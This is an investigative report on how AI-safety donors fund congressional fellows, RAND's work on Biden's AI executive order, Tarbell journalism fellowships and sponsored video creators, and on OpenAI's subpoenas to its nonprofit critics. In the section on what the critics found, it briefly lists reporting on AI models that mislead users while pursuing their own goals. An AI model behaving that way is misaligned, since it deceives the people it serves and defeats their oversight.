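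In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational. According to the Senate Ethics Committee (2021), the office must report a fellow's outside pay when the fellow starts, every quarter after that, and when the fellow leaves. A full-time fellow staying more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Those paid above a threshold ($132,552 in 2021) must disclose their own finances.

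Offices did not always comply. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* examined all 2,014 reports on Senate fellows on file in April 2016. About 27% omitted the source of the fellow's pay and about 24% omitted the amount. The forms were public, but people had to visit a Senate office during business hours to read them. The House kept no records of its fellows. These figures are a decade old and predate Horizon, but they show how a donor can publish a grant on its website while the public record of a particular office does not show who pays its staff.

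The 1970 act does govern loans of staff to federal agencies. A university or nonprofit keeps the expert on its payroll, and the agency may reimburse it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024) pointed out that agencies do not have to report these loans to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Outsiders therefore have no central list to consult.

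### Company-funded fellows

In December 2023 Bordelon reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also funding key congressional staff in the AI debate, as Open Philanthropy was. The companies had a more direct stake than a foundation did, because new rules would apply to their products.

Industries had used such fellowships for decades. POGO found that the contractor that manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory had kept at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. Alexander became the senior Republican on the subcommittee that sets the laboratory's budget, and later chaired the subcommittee. In 2015, while one of these fellows was working for him on a $168,000 salary, Alexander led a successful effort to exempt the Energy Department's laboratories from a law on wasteful computer spending.

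The comparison makes Horizon's programme look less unusual, and in one respect less troubling, because the Oak Ridge contractor stood to gain directly from the decisions of the senator's subcommittee. It doesn't show that either arrangement was good. Congress has cut its own research staff heavily, and offices accept outside fellows partly because they can't afford that expertise, which gives an opening to any sponsor willing to pay for it.

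### RAND and Biden's executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to give the government information about their training and the results of safety tests. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write safety standards.

In December Bordelon reported that RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had helped write the order. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House until June 2022. He had earlier founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding.

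Open Philanthropy gave RAND two gifts for AI-related work that year. Matheny used the first, $5.5 million in April, to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October. Open Philanthropy also reports a separate gift of $14 million for work on biosecurity. Matheny could spend all three at his discretion. Open Philanthropy wrote that it made the April gift partly because his earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. It trusted his judgement, and had less formal control over the money than a contract for a particular report would have given it.

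The October gift came in the same month as the order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. The April gift could have, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether it covered the salaries of those who advised the White House.

The fullest public account of what RAND did comes from an opponent of the order, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In a letter to Matheny that the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz cited Politico's finding that a senior RAND scientist and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, above all for Section 4. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. In October 2023, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export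 controls and an executive action due the following week, the Washington Examiner reported.

RAND did not deny taking part. According to Cruz, its spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said RAND exists to research important current topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which could be true even if his staff wrote drafts.

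Much of the dispute is about what kind of help RAND gave. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that a think tank is running an "influence operation" when it makes the first recommendation instead of helping officials carry out their own plans. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated the remark. By that standard most think tanks run influence operations, because proposing policies is a large part of their work. How officials used the drafts matters more than what the help is called. If they asked several organisations for text and chose among them, RAND was one adviser of many, but if they took Section 4 mostly from RAND, its staff had unusual power over a federal rule. Politico's account is consistent with both possibilities.

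The six matches Cruz found between the RAND testimony and the order are weaker evidence of RAND's influence than the drafts are. The testimony came six weeks before the order, when the White House had probably settled much of the text, and RAND staff may have recommended things they knew officials already favoured. Broad recommendations would also match almost any order on the subject. Cruz had his own reasons to attack the order, which he presented as a plan to censor speech, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies".

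Like Cruz, the House Science Committee raised concerns about RAND. In December 2023 it wrote to NIST about how the agency was carrying out its new duties and how far research from groups like RAND might shape them, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023).

### The first lobbyists

Fellows and think tanks are not supposed to lobby for their sponsors. In February 2024 Bordelon reported that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and the Center for AI Safety had begun to lobby openly. Both had registered their first lobbyists, and each had spent close to $100,000 in a quarter.

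Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, or about $17 million a quarter on average. That is more than eighty times what the two safety groups spent together. The companies' total comes from an earlier year and covers every subject they lobbied on, so the gap on AI alone was smaller, but the two sides would have spent similar amounts only if it was a tiny fraction of that size.

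Lobbying reports, however, leave out most of what donors spent in Washington. Twelve fellows at Horizon's current pay would cost about $1.8 million a year. Adding that to a year of the two groups' lobbying gives $2.6 million, under 4% of the companies' $69 million. Including Open Philanthropy's $16 million for RAND raises the total to more than a quarter of the companies' figure. A full comparison would also count the companies' own gifts to think tanks and fellowships, so these figures do not show that the donors came close to matching them. On these figures, Open Philanthropy's largest investment in Washington was in research and training, which is consistent with Luke Muehlhauser's remarks about people working behind the scenes.

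### What became of the programmes and the order

The programmes continued after the publicity. Horizon now has more than 100 fellows and alumni. Binghamton University's copy of its latest call for applications includes a new senior level for people with at least twelve years' experience, and a separate fellowship that places experienced staff in the executive branch as quickly as possible. Open Philanthropy gave a further $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center after July 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025.

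The order did not outlast Biden's presidency. In January 2025 Trump told officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Some of the policy later returned. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Trump's renamed version of Biden's AI Safety Institute, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported the agreements. On 2 June Trump signed his own order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony because of doubts about a similar policy, according to O'Brien (2026), *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

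An administration full of the movement's critics adopted a similar policy after watching AI improve for another year and a half, which is some evidence that governments can become interested in testing AI models without effective altruist advisers. The evidence is not conclusive, because Biden's officials had built the institute that did the testing, and people who shared the donors' concerns may still have been advising the government.

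### Whether any policy can be traced to a fellow

POGO's study includes a good example of such a trace, with the sponsor's position, the text of a bill and the fellow's own account of working on it. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, paid Robert Bartolo to work for Senator Bob Casey in 2014 and 2015. Casey introduced a bill to build charging and fuelling stations for clean vehicles along highways. The bill closely resembled IEEE-USA's published recommendations, and Bartolo wrote in his final report that he had tried to work parts of the bill into other legislation.

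Horizon's critics have not produced anything comparable. Their closest evidence concerns export controls, the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Neither profile credits the fellow with a provision. The Washington Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would let American customers buy the best chips ahead of foreign ones. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it. National security hawks had their own reasons to want such a law, so the timing is very weak evidence of the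 fellow's influence.

The evidence is better for senior officials. Ben Buchanan built his career at Matheny's former centre at Georgetown, which Open Philanthropy had supported, and joined the Biden White House on loan from it. Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the administration's attempt to restrict chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying his salary but that the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

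RAND's part in Section 4 is therefore the best evidence that the funding caused a policy, though it concerns a grantee's staff, not a fellow. RAND's staff probably influenced the order, but the White House might well have asked for their help without Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts. Matheny had worked in that White House before the gifts, and RAND has advised presidents for decades.

Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and Horizon, and other ties between them strengthen the case for coordination. RAND took in Horizon fellows, and Matheny at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board. People this closely connected almost certainly shared information and may well have done some joint planning, but nobody has published an instruction from Open Philanthropy to either organisation.

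The evidence only partly supports the claim of concealment. Open Philanthropy published its grants to RAND, and Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, so "covertly" overstates what they did. But the donors behind nearly half of Horizon's recorded income are unknown, and a constituent could have met a House fellow when no official record showed who paid that fellow.

Nothing in these reports shows that the fellows or RAND acted to benefit the funders' investments. Cruz suspected that they had, and asked RAND to reply by 27 September 2024 with a detailed description of its part in the order, the names of everyone who had worked on it, and the names of any staff whom other organisations had paid. A full reply would be better evidence of whether they did so than any list of grants.

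## Grants to journalists and online creators

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism recruits people, teaches them about AI, introduces them to newsrooms that are short of money, and pays their salaries while they work there. Horizon does roughly the same in Congress. Critics say donors have used Tarbell to buy alarming coverage of AI. Newer programmes for video makers face a similar accusation.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism was founded in 2022 and is named after Ida Tarbell, whose reporting helped to break up Standard Oil. A grants database, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, records almost $26 million in gifts to the centre by autumn 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million (89%), Jaan Tallinn $2.1 million (8%) and the Future of Life Institute $150,000. The database omits some family foundations that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists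 without amounts, so Coefficient's true share may be slightly lower. Even so, Tarbell depends on Coefficient more than the field as a whole does. Coefficient has given Tarbell about twice the $11.8 million that Weiss-Blatt traced to educational videos.

### How a fellow gets into a newsroom

The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* sets out the timetable for the class that starts in June 2027. Applicants take a work test and interview with Tarbell before meeting newsrooms. Fellows spend three months learning about AI and journalism, mostly online, and then nine months as full-time reporters, with a possible additional year. Salaries run from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review.

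The newsroom's editors, not Tarbell, supervise the fellows, according to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media. They spoke to Tani (2025) for *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, an article on the commercial news site Semafor. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told him that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles".

Any influence would therefore come mostly from selection and training, as with Horizon. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But understanding of AI is hard to judge neutrally, because someone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years could easily mistake an applicant's doubts about that for ignorance.

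Shakeel Hashim, then Tarbell's grants director, told Filan in autumn 2024 that the centre wanted journalists to cover AI "with the seriousness we think it deserves" (*Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*). He thought most journalists did not believe AI could ever do nearly everything a person can, let alone soon. He called their scepticism justified, given how often technologists had exaggerated, but wanted them to explore what would follow if the companies were right. Tarbell's training also introduces fellows to experts they can call later, which may affect whom they quote.

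An advertisement to effective altruists, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, gave a more political reason to apply, saying that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold the big AI laboratories to account. Tarbell may still have left editors alone, but the advertisement shows that it hoped the journalism would affect policy.

Tarbell's fellowship seems to keep fewer people in its field than Horizon's does. Tarbell's fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, reports that 42% of former fellows moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, compared with Horizon's figure of over 90% for policy jobs. Other Tarbell alumni freelance or stay at their host newsroom for another year with Tarbell's funding.

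### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The story included the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. In December, Tani revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC, which then quietly added a note about the connection.

This is the best evidence of concealment in funded journalism. The institute's gift was less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded income, so it is unlikely to have influenced the story, but readers should have known about it from the start. The failure was mainly NBC's, since Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. But Tarbell does not make disclosure a condition of that support, and a note that mentions only Tarbell will mean little to a reader who has never heard of Coefficient Giving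 or Moskovitz.

OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Crosson said it was telling that the company had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. An executive at one of Tarbell's partner outlets said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Coefficient said it was not involved in coverage decisions.

Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic and some favourable to AI, but thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an outside organisation with a point of view. Semafor had taken a fellow itself and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani also asked a specialist in nonprofit media ethics for an opinion, but the specialist had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined.

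### What the critics found

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* appeared around the time Tani began asking questions. The newspaper reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It noted that the class had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

Its list of subjects does not fit very well with the accusation that donors were paying for stories about extinction. The fellows wrote about chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. One subject, models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals, is central to the case for existential risk. Most of the others are present harms of the kind Weiss-Blatt left out of her count.

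The newspaper also pointed out, as a criticism of the fellows, that negative headlines attract more readers. But the same incentive applies to reporters without donor support, so it could explain a gloomy tone without any grants. The article makes a better argument about jobs. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its fellow arrived on a salary paid by someone else. In a shrinking newsroom, a donor can keep one subject covered while other subjects lose their reporters.

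In a second Examiner article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (September 2026) added the claim of a commercial motive. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, but showing that the investment affected the journalism would require evidence that funded reporters treated Anthropic more gently than its rivals. Tani found that fellows had criticised Anthropic too.

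The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, focused on Tarbell's smaller grants for individual stories. It calculated that the centre paid more than $7,600 per article on average, and up to $20,000. That is a lot for a freelance article, but the programme was small. Tarbell had committed about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). At $7,600 each, that would pay for only about 53 articles. The fellowship costs far more. Sixteen fellows on today's lowest salary would together earn $900,000 in nine months.

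The newsletter also made a more serious argument about selection. Tarbell says that independent judges score grant applications and that its staff never see a story before publication. The Dossier replied that staff make the final choice when the judges disagree, and that choosing which ideas to pay for is a kind of editing. This is right, although it applies to every foundation that supports journalism. The newsletter admitted that there was no public memo ordering reporters to write anything. Its evidence therefore supports influence through selection but not central direction.

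SEJ's *DEADLINE*, a public notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists about the July 2026 round, lists the subjects Tarbell asks for, including accountability reporting on AI companies, policy and politics, explainers, and AI in government and the armed forces. A reporter could win a grant for work on any of these without mentioning extinction. An article on how much AI helps a hospital would be a less obvious fit.

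### The $10 million fund

In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell would spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on grants to newsrooms and other ambitious projects, 25 times what it had committed in grants over the previous four years. Most awards will be between $50,000 and $500,000, according to Abu-Fadel, and a few could run to several million.

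The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make for NPR. Roose wrote the article behind Sacks's June 2025 attack on Obama. The grant came more than a year later, so it can't have funded that article. But one of the best-known journalists on the subject now makes a programme with money from a group that depends on Coefficient. Newton had worked with Tarbell before through his newsletter, Platformer, and Roose said the centre had not interfered with editorial decisions there.

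NPR will receive another $250,000 for coverage of AI, politics and money. The fund's priorities include how AI companies, and political groups aligned with them, influence American politics and regulation. Anthropic and its allies fit that description, so the test of the fund's independence will be whether it also pays for investigations of them. Paying for an investigation of Coefficient would be a harder test. Crosson said one firewall separates donors from Tarbell's work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms, but an editor could still guess which proposals a funder would like.

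### Whether funded reporters cover AI differently

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of funded and unfunded reporters. The Examiner looked only at fellows, so even if a third of their articles concerned safety or regulation, that share could be higher or lower than their colleagues'.

The closest thing to a comparison between Tarbell's journalists and their colleagues comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety lab Apollo Research. In a review that Manifund reproduces, he wrote that Tarbell's journalists had often asked him better questions than their senior colleagues, and that their articles contained far fewer factual errors. He said he did not mean that they agreed with him. But he was describing only the reporters who had contacted him, and he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell.

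A proper study would collect everything the host newsrooms published about AI in the year or two before and after each fellow arrived. Readers who could not see the bylines would record each article's subject and tone, whom it quoted, and whether the newsroom later corrected it. Comparing fellows with colleagues on the same desk would show whether their work differed.

It would not show that the money made the difference, because Tarbell may choose people who were already worried about AI. Researchers could test whether the money mattered by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but they would need Tarbell's applicant scores. If those applicants found other reporting jobs and wrote about the same dangers just as often, the fellowship changed little except who paid the fellows.

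The study would also have to look at each newsroom's whole output. Suppose a newsroom publishes 100 articles about AI a month, 20 of them about catastrophic risk, and a new fellow writes ten more on that risk. If colleagues write ten fewer on it and cover chip prices instead, the number of articles about catastrophic risk stays the same. If the colleagues change nothing, its share of the AI coverage rises from 20% to 27%. Sixteen fellows are too few for a reliable answer, so the researchers would need several classes of fellows.

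One reason to expect a small effect comes from within the movement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, reviewed Tarbell for donors in 2025 and wondered whether people who wanted to do this work needed fellowships. He said he never had trouble finding AI reporting to read.

### Firewalls in other subjects

Foundations have long paid for reporting on subjects they care about, including health and the environment. The Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of American newsrooms, has a standard that lets a newsroom accept money to cover a particular topic, but the newsroom must keep full control of the coverage and give the donor no right to review it. Many of the association's newsrooms follow this standard. AJI, the institute behind the Washington news site NOTUS, quotes it in its own policy, and The Examination, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates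 threats to health, adopts it in its *Policies*.

Tarbell's promises are similar, so its arrangement is not unusual. Placing reporters in newsrooms is not unusual either. Report for America's *2026 Host Newsrooms* lists reporters assigned to cover the Colorado River, agriculture and the rural environment. Hashim said Tarbell had taken some inspiration from groups that connect journalists with climate experts.

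Funding arrangements differ in whether the newsroom or the funder chooses the subject first. According to the Associated Press' *How does AP work with foundations and nonprofits?*, the agency first decides what it wants to cover better, then looks for foundations interested in that area and reviews their commitment to editorial independence. Tarbell starts with AI as the subject and looks for newsrooms that will take a reporter. The Associated Press could still choose its priorities with likely donors in mind, but its procedure leaves the first decision to journalists, which a firewall protecting only the finished story would not do.

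Other funders pay for AI journalism with different aims. In September 2026, OpenAI doubled its support for the Lenfest Institute's newsroom fellowships by adding $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The added support equals Tarbell's entire new fund and comes from a company that those newsrooms cover.

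The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists who will each receive up to $25,000. The centre objects to technology companies "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and wants reporting on present harms. It also requires each fellow to carry out a plan to share their findings with communities and policymakers, which is closer to advocacy than anything in Tarbell's published terms. Any objection to Tarbell for having a view about AI would therefore apply to the Pulitzer Center too.

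### Sponsored and trained video makers

For most of the past decade, the donors tried to persuade elite institutions. By April 2026, some AI safety groups were also trying to reach the general public through popular video makers, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a "digital media accelerator" started in 2025. The institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on the program, according to the application form. A full year at that rate would cost $1.2 million, less than 3% of the institute's 2025 spending, and would give 30 projects an average of $40,000 each.

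ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, pays creators directly. Its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Money can clearly buy an audience, but whether it also buys agreement is less clear. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science programme by the YouTube star Hank Green, which drew 1.8 million views. Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took other views seriously and wanted his audience to hear them.

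The terms of these deals are mostly unknown, and the Post did not report what the accelerator's contracts require. It did report that the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced creators, required 60% of a fellow's output during those weeks to concern AI's effects on society. The rule did not dictate fellows' opinions, and they could cover job losses as well as catastrophe. One fellow posted mainly about work.

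Much of what is known about another programme, Plz Don't Kill Us, comes from Transformer, an AI publication with its own ties to the donors. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that the publication is a project of the Tarbell Center and that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but that neither chooses or reviews its stories. Transformer promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on its funders. Tarbell's fundraising page calls it "an in-house publication", and in 2024 Hashim wrote Transformer while directing Tarbell's grants. Transformer is therefore not an outside observer of this dispute, though its reporters may well be independent in practice.

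Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, an account of the programme, is nevertheless unflattering in places. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free in a converted Berkeley hotel throughout July 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on existential risk from AI, paid part of the cost. Each participant had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The videos could be about anything, as long as they were not needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed".

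Many of the videos were not about AI. The most popular one in the programme's feed was a joke about a friend who texts her former boyfriend. Another participant drew more than six million views with a video correcting false claims about how much water data centres use, which, if anything, helps the industry.

But the reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that argued against taking extinction seriously. Ronny Fernandez, an organiser, said he would have encouraged such a video, but acknowledged that participants who thought the organisers were cool would have some incentive to agree with them. The organisers also chose the participants, who then lived for weeks among people worried about AI. This could have produced the same result without any rule about content.

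The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the movement behind the programme a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm had just finished an eight-week course for content creators, and groups opposed to regulation have also paid influencers. When Transformer asked about the charge of manufacturing a grassroots movement, one participant replied, "That does fit the technical definition." But the programme had a public website and advertised for applicants, so it was not strictly astroturfing. Even so, a viewer who came across one of the videos on TikTok might not have known that the programme existed.

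Neither the Post nor Transformer checked how many of the videos named a sponsor, and neither mentions a contract requiring creators to do so. American endorsement rules require creators to disclose payment for promoting a product, but they probably don't apply to opinions about AI policy. For the accelerator, a researcher could check disclosure in a few days by getting the list of 30 projects from the institute and watching what they produced.

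Another organiser, who goes by keltan and works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a longer-term plan in which it would be valuable to have connections with popular creators the programme had helped succeed. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," keltan said. Disclosure would be harder to arrange for this plan. If the organisers later asked those creators to promote a bill in the same week, that would be joint planning, but the videos might not name a sponsor because nobody had paid for them.

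## OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics

In August 2025, as part of a lawsuit it was fighting, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. It demanded their donor lists and private messages. Without the power to subpoena, people who suspect that a group has hidden funders can usually do little more than search its tax returns and ask.

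Elon Musk had brought the lawsuit to stop OpenAI from restructuring into a for-profit business. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In its counterclaims of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of trying to destroy it through press attacks, "harassing legal claims" and a "sham bid" for its assets. In August the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Musk had to face OpenAI's harassment claims, according to Malay Mail (2025). These claims gave OpenAI a legal reason to ask who was behind its critics, because if Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company, the payments could have been part of the campaign it alleged.

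A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In an American federal lawsuit, either side's lawyers can send one to a person or organisation outside the case without first asking a judge. The request must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the lawyers must avoid putting an undue burden on the recipient. A recipient who thinks a request for documents goes too far can object in writing, and then doesn't have to hand over the disputed material unless the lawyers persuade a judge to order it. The recipient can also ask a judge to cancel the subpoena.

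*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, identified seven recipients: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), which was written by a Tarbell fellow and which OpenAI later complained about, also counted at least seven. The Verge is a commercial outlet, but its owner, Vox Media, has had Tarbell fellows too. The main facts don't depend on either article, because OpenAI itself published the demands it sent to Encode and The Midas Project.

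### What OpenAI asked for

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted on X the list of requests to Encode, and Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed it in *OpenAI #15*, a harshly critical account of the affair. Six of the nine requests concerned bids to buy OpenAI or Encode's possible ties to Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025 and had reportedly tried to bring Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, into the bid.

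The other three requests went much further. OpenAI asked for documents showing "all of ENCODE's funding sources", with the name of every donor and the amount and date of each gift. It also asked for everything Encode had on OpenAI's governance and structure, and for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". SB 53, a California law, requires certain developers of advanced AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators were still debating it when the subpoena arrived, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the end of September.

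OpenAI's subpoena to The Midas Project also requested the names of all the group's funders and its documents on OpenAI's structure, but did not mention SB 53. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to answer requests about two other California bills: SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

Kwon said Encode had sided with Musk in court while its funding "has not been fully disclosed". He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". In a later post he gave a similar reason for the other subpoenas. He called the demands routine and said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents, then negotiate a smaller set. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had earlier complained that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when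 asked who funds them, according to The Decoder.

The recipients thought OpenAI was trying to frighten them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that OpenAI had used "the pretext of their lawsuit against Elon Musk to intimidate their critics". He said that Musk did not fund Encode and that its staff had never spoken to him. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, wrote on X that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish".

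Encode's support for Musk's case is weak evidence that he was paying it. In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode asked the court to hear its views as an outsider and backed only the part of Musk's motion that would have blocked the restructuring. Encode argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had a legal duty to put safety and the public first, while directors of the planned company would have to balance any public benefit against shareholders' profits. A group worried about AI safety could easily hold that view without Musk's money. Former OpenAI employees also tried to file a brief against the restructuring, but the court refused it because it contained factual assertions, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*.

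Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and had since campaigned with several of the recipients, pointed out that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed briefs in the case. All three, like Encode, had campaigned against the restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware were then reviewing. Their opposition to the restructuring explains OpenAI's choice of targets better than SB 53 does. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, after Newsom had signed the bill, though its president, Max Tegmark, had received a personal one in August. But neither the restructuring nor Kwon's answer that "all" is standard wording explains why OpenAI asked for Encode's messages about SB 53.

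Some observers doubted that OpenAI's leaders had planned to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, but he thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. The litigator Ray Seilie noted that OpenAI could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a full day, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* (2025). A deputy sheriff interrupted Calvin's dinner to deliver the subpoena, but this may have been routine. Kwon said that the law firm had used its usual delivery company, that deputies often do this work part-time, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand.

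Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the subpoenas, writing that "this doesn't seem great". He said he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

### Who funds Encode and The Midas Project

Encode's *Donate* page names seven institutional funders. Two of them, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support many other AI safety groups. The other five are the Archewell Foundation, America's Promise Alliance, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the We Are Family Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund. Encode also takes money from individuals, including ordinary employees of all the leading AI companies. It refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of the leading AI companies.

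Musk is not on the list, but about a decade ago he gave seed money to the Future of Life Institute, which is. The institute's grants to Encode almost certainly came far more from Vitalik Buterin's $665 million gift than from Musk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund fits Kwon's suspicion a little better, because its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who has a possible commercial motive as an early investor in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that is not Musk's. Encode's ban on money from AI executives does not cover investors.

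Kwon was right that Encode had not disclosed everything. Its list has no amounts or dates and does not name individual donors. Page replied that OpenAI needed only to read Encode's brief, which says that nobody except Encode or its lawyers gave money "intended to fund the preparation or submission of the brief". But that statement covers only money given for the brief, so it would still be true if a donor had paid for Encode's staff and offices.

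Johnston told The Verge that The Midas Project's tax return showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, and joked that if Musk were funding it, he would "have to be very thrifty about it". *The Midas Project*, Johnston's earlier post on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, reported about $50,000 in the bank and some pending grants, which he expected to last the group about a year. These are tiny sums for a secret campaign by the world's richest man, but the group has been less clear about where its money comes from.

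Before OpenAI did, a reader of an effective altruism forum had asked who was behind The Midas Project. The reader's comment, *Is there a reason it’s impossible to find out who is involved*, said that it could be "a competitor of the company you are targeting". Johnston replied that nonprofits must by law publish details of their funding. Those details need not include the donors' names, so his reply was only partly reassuring.

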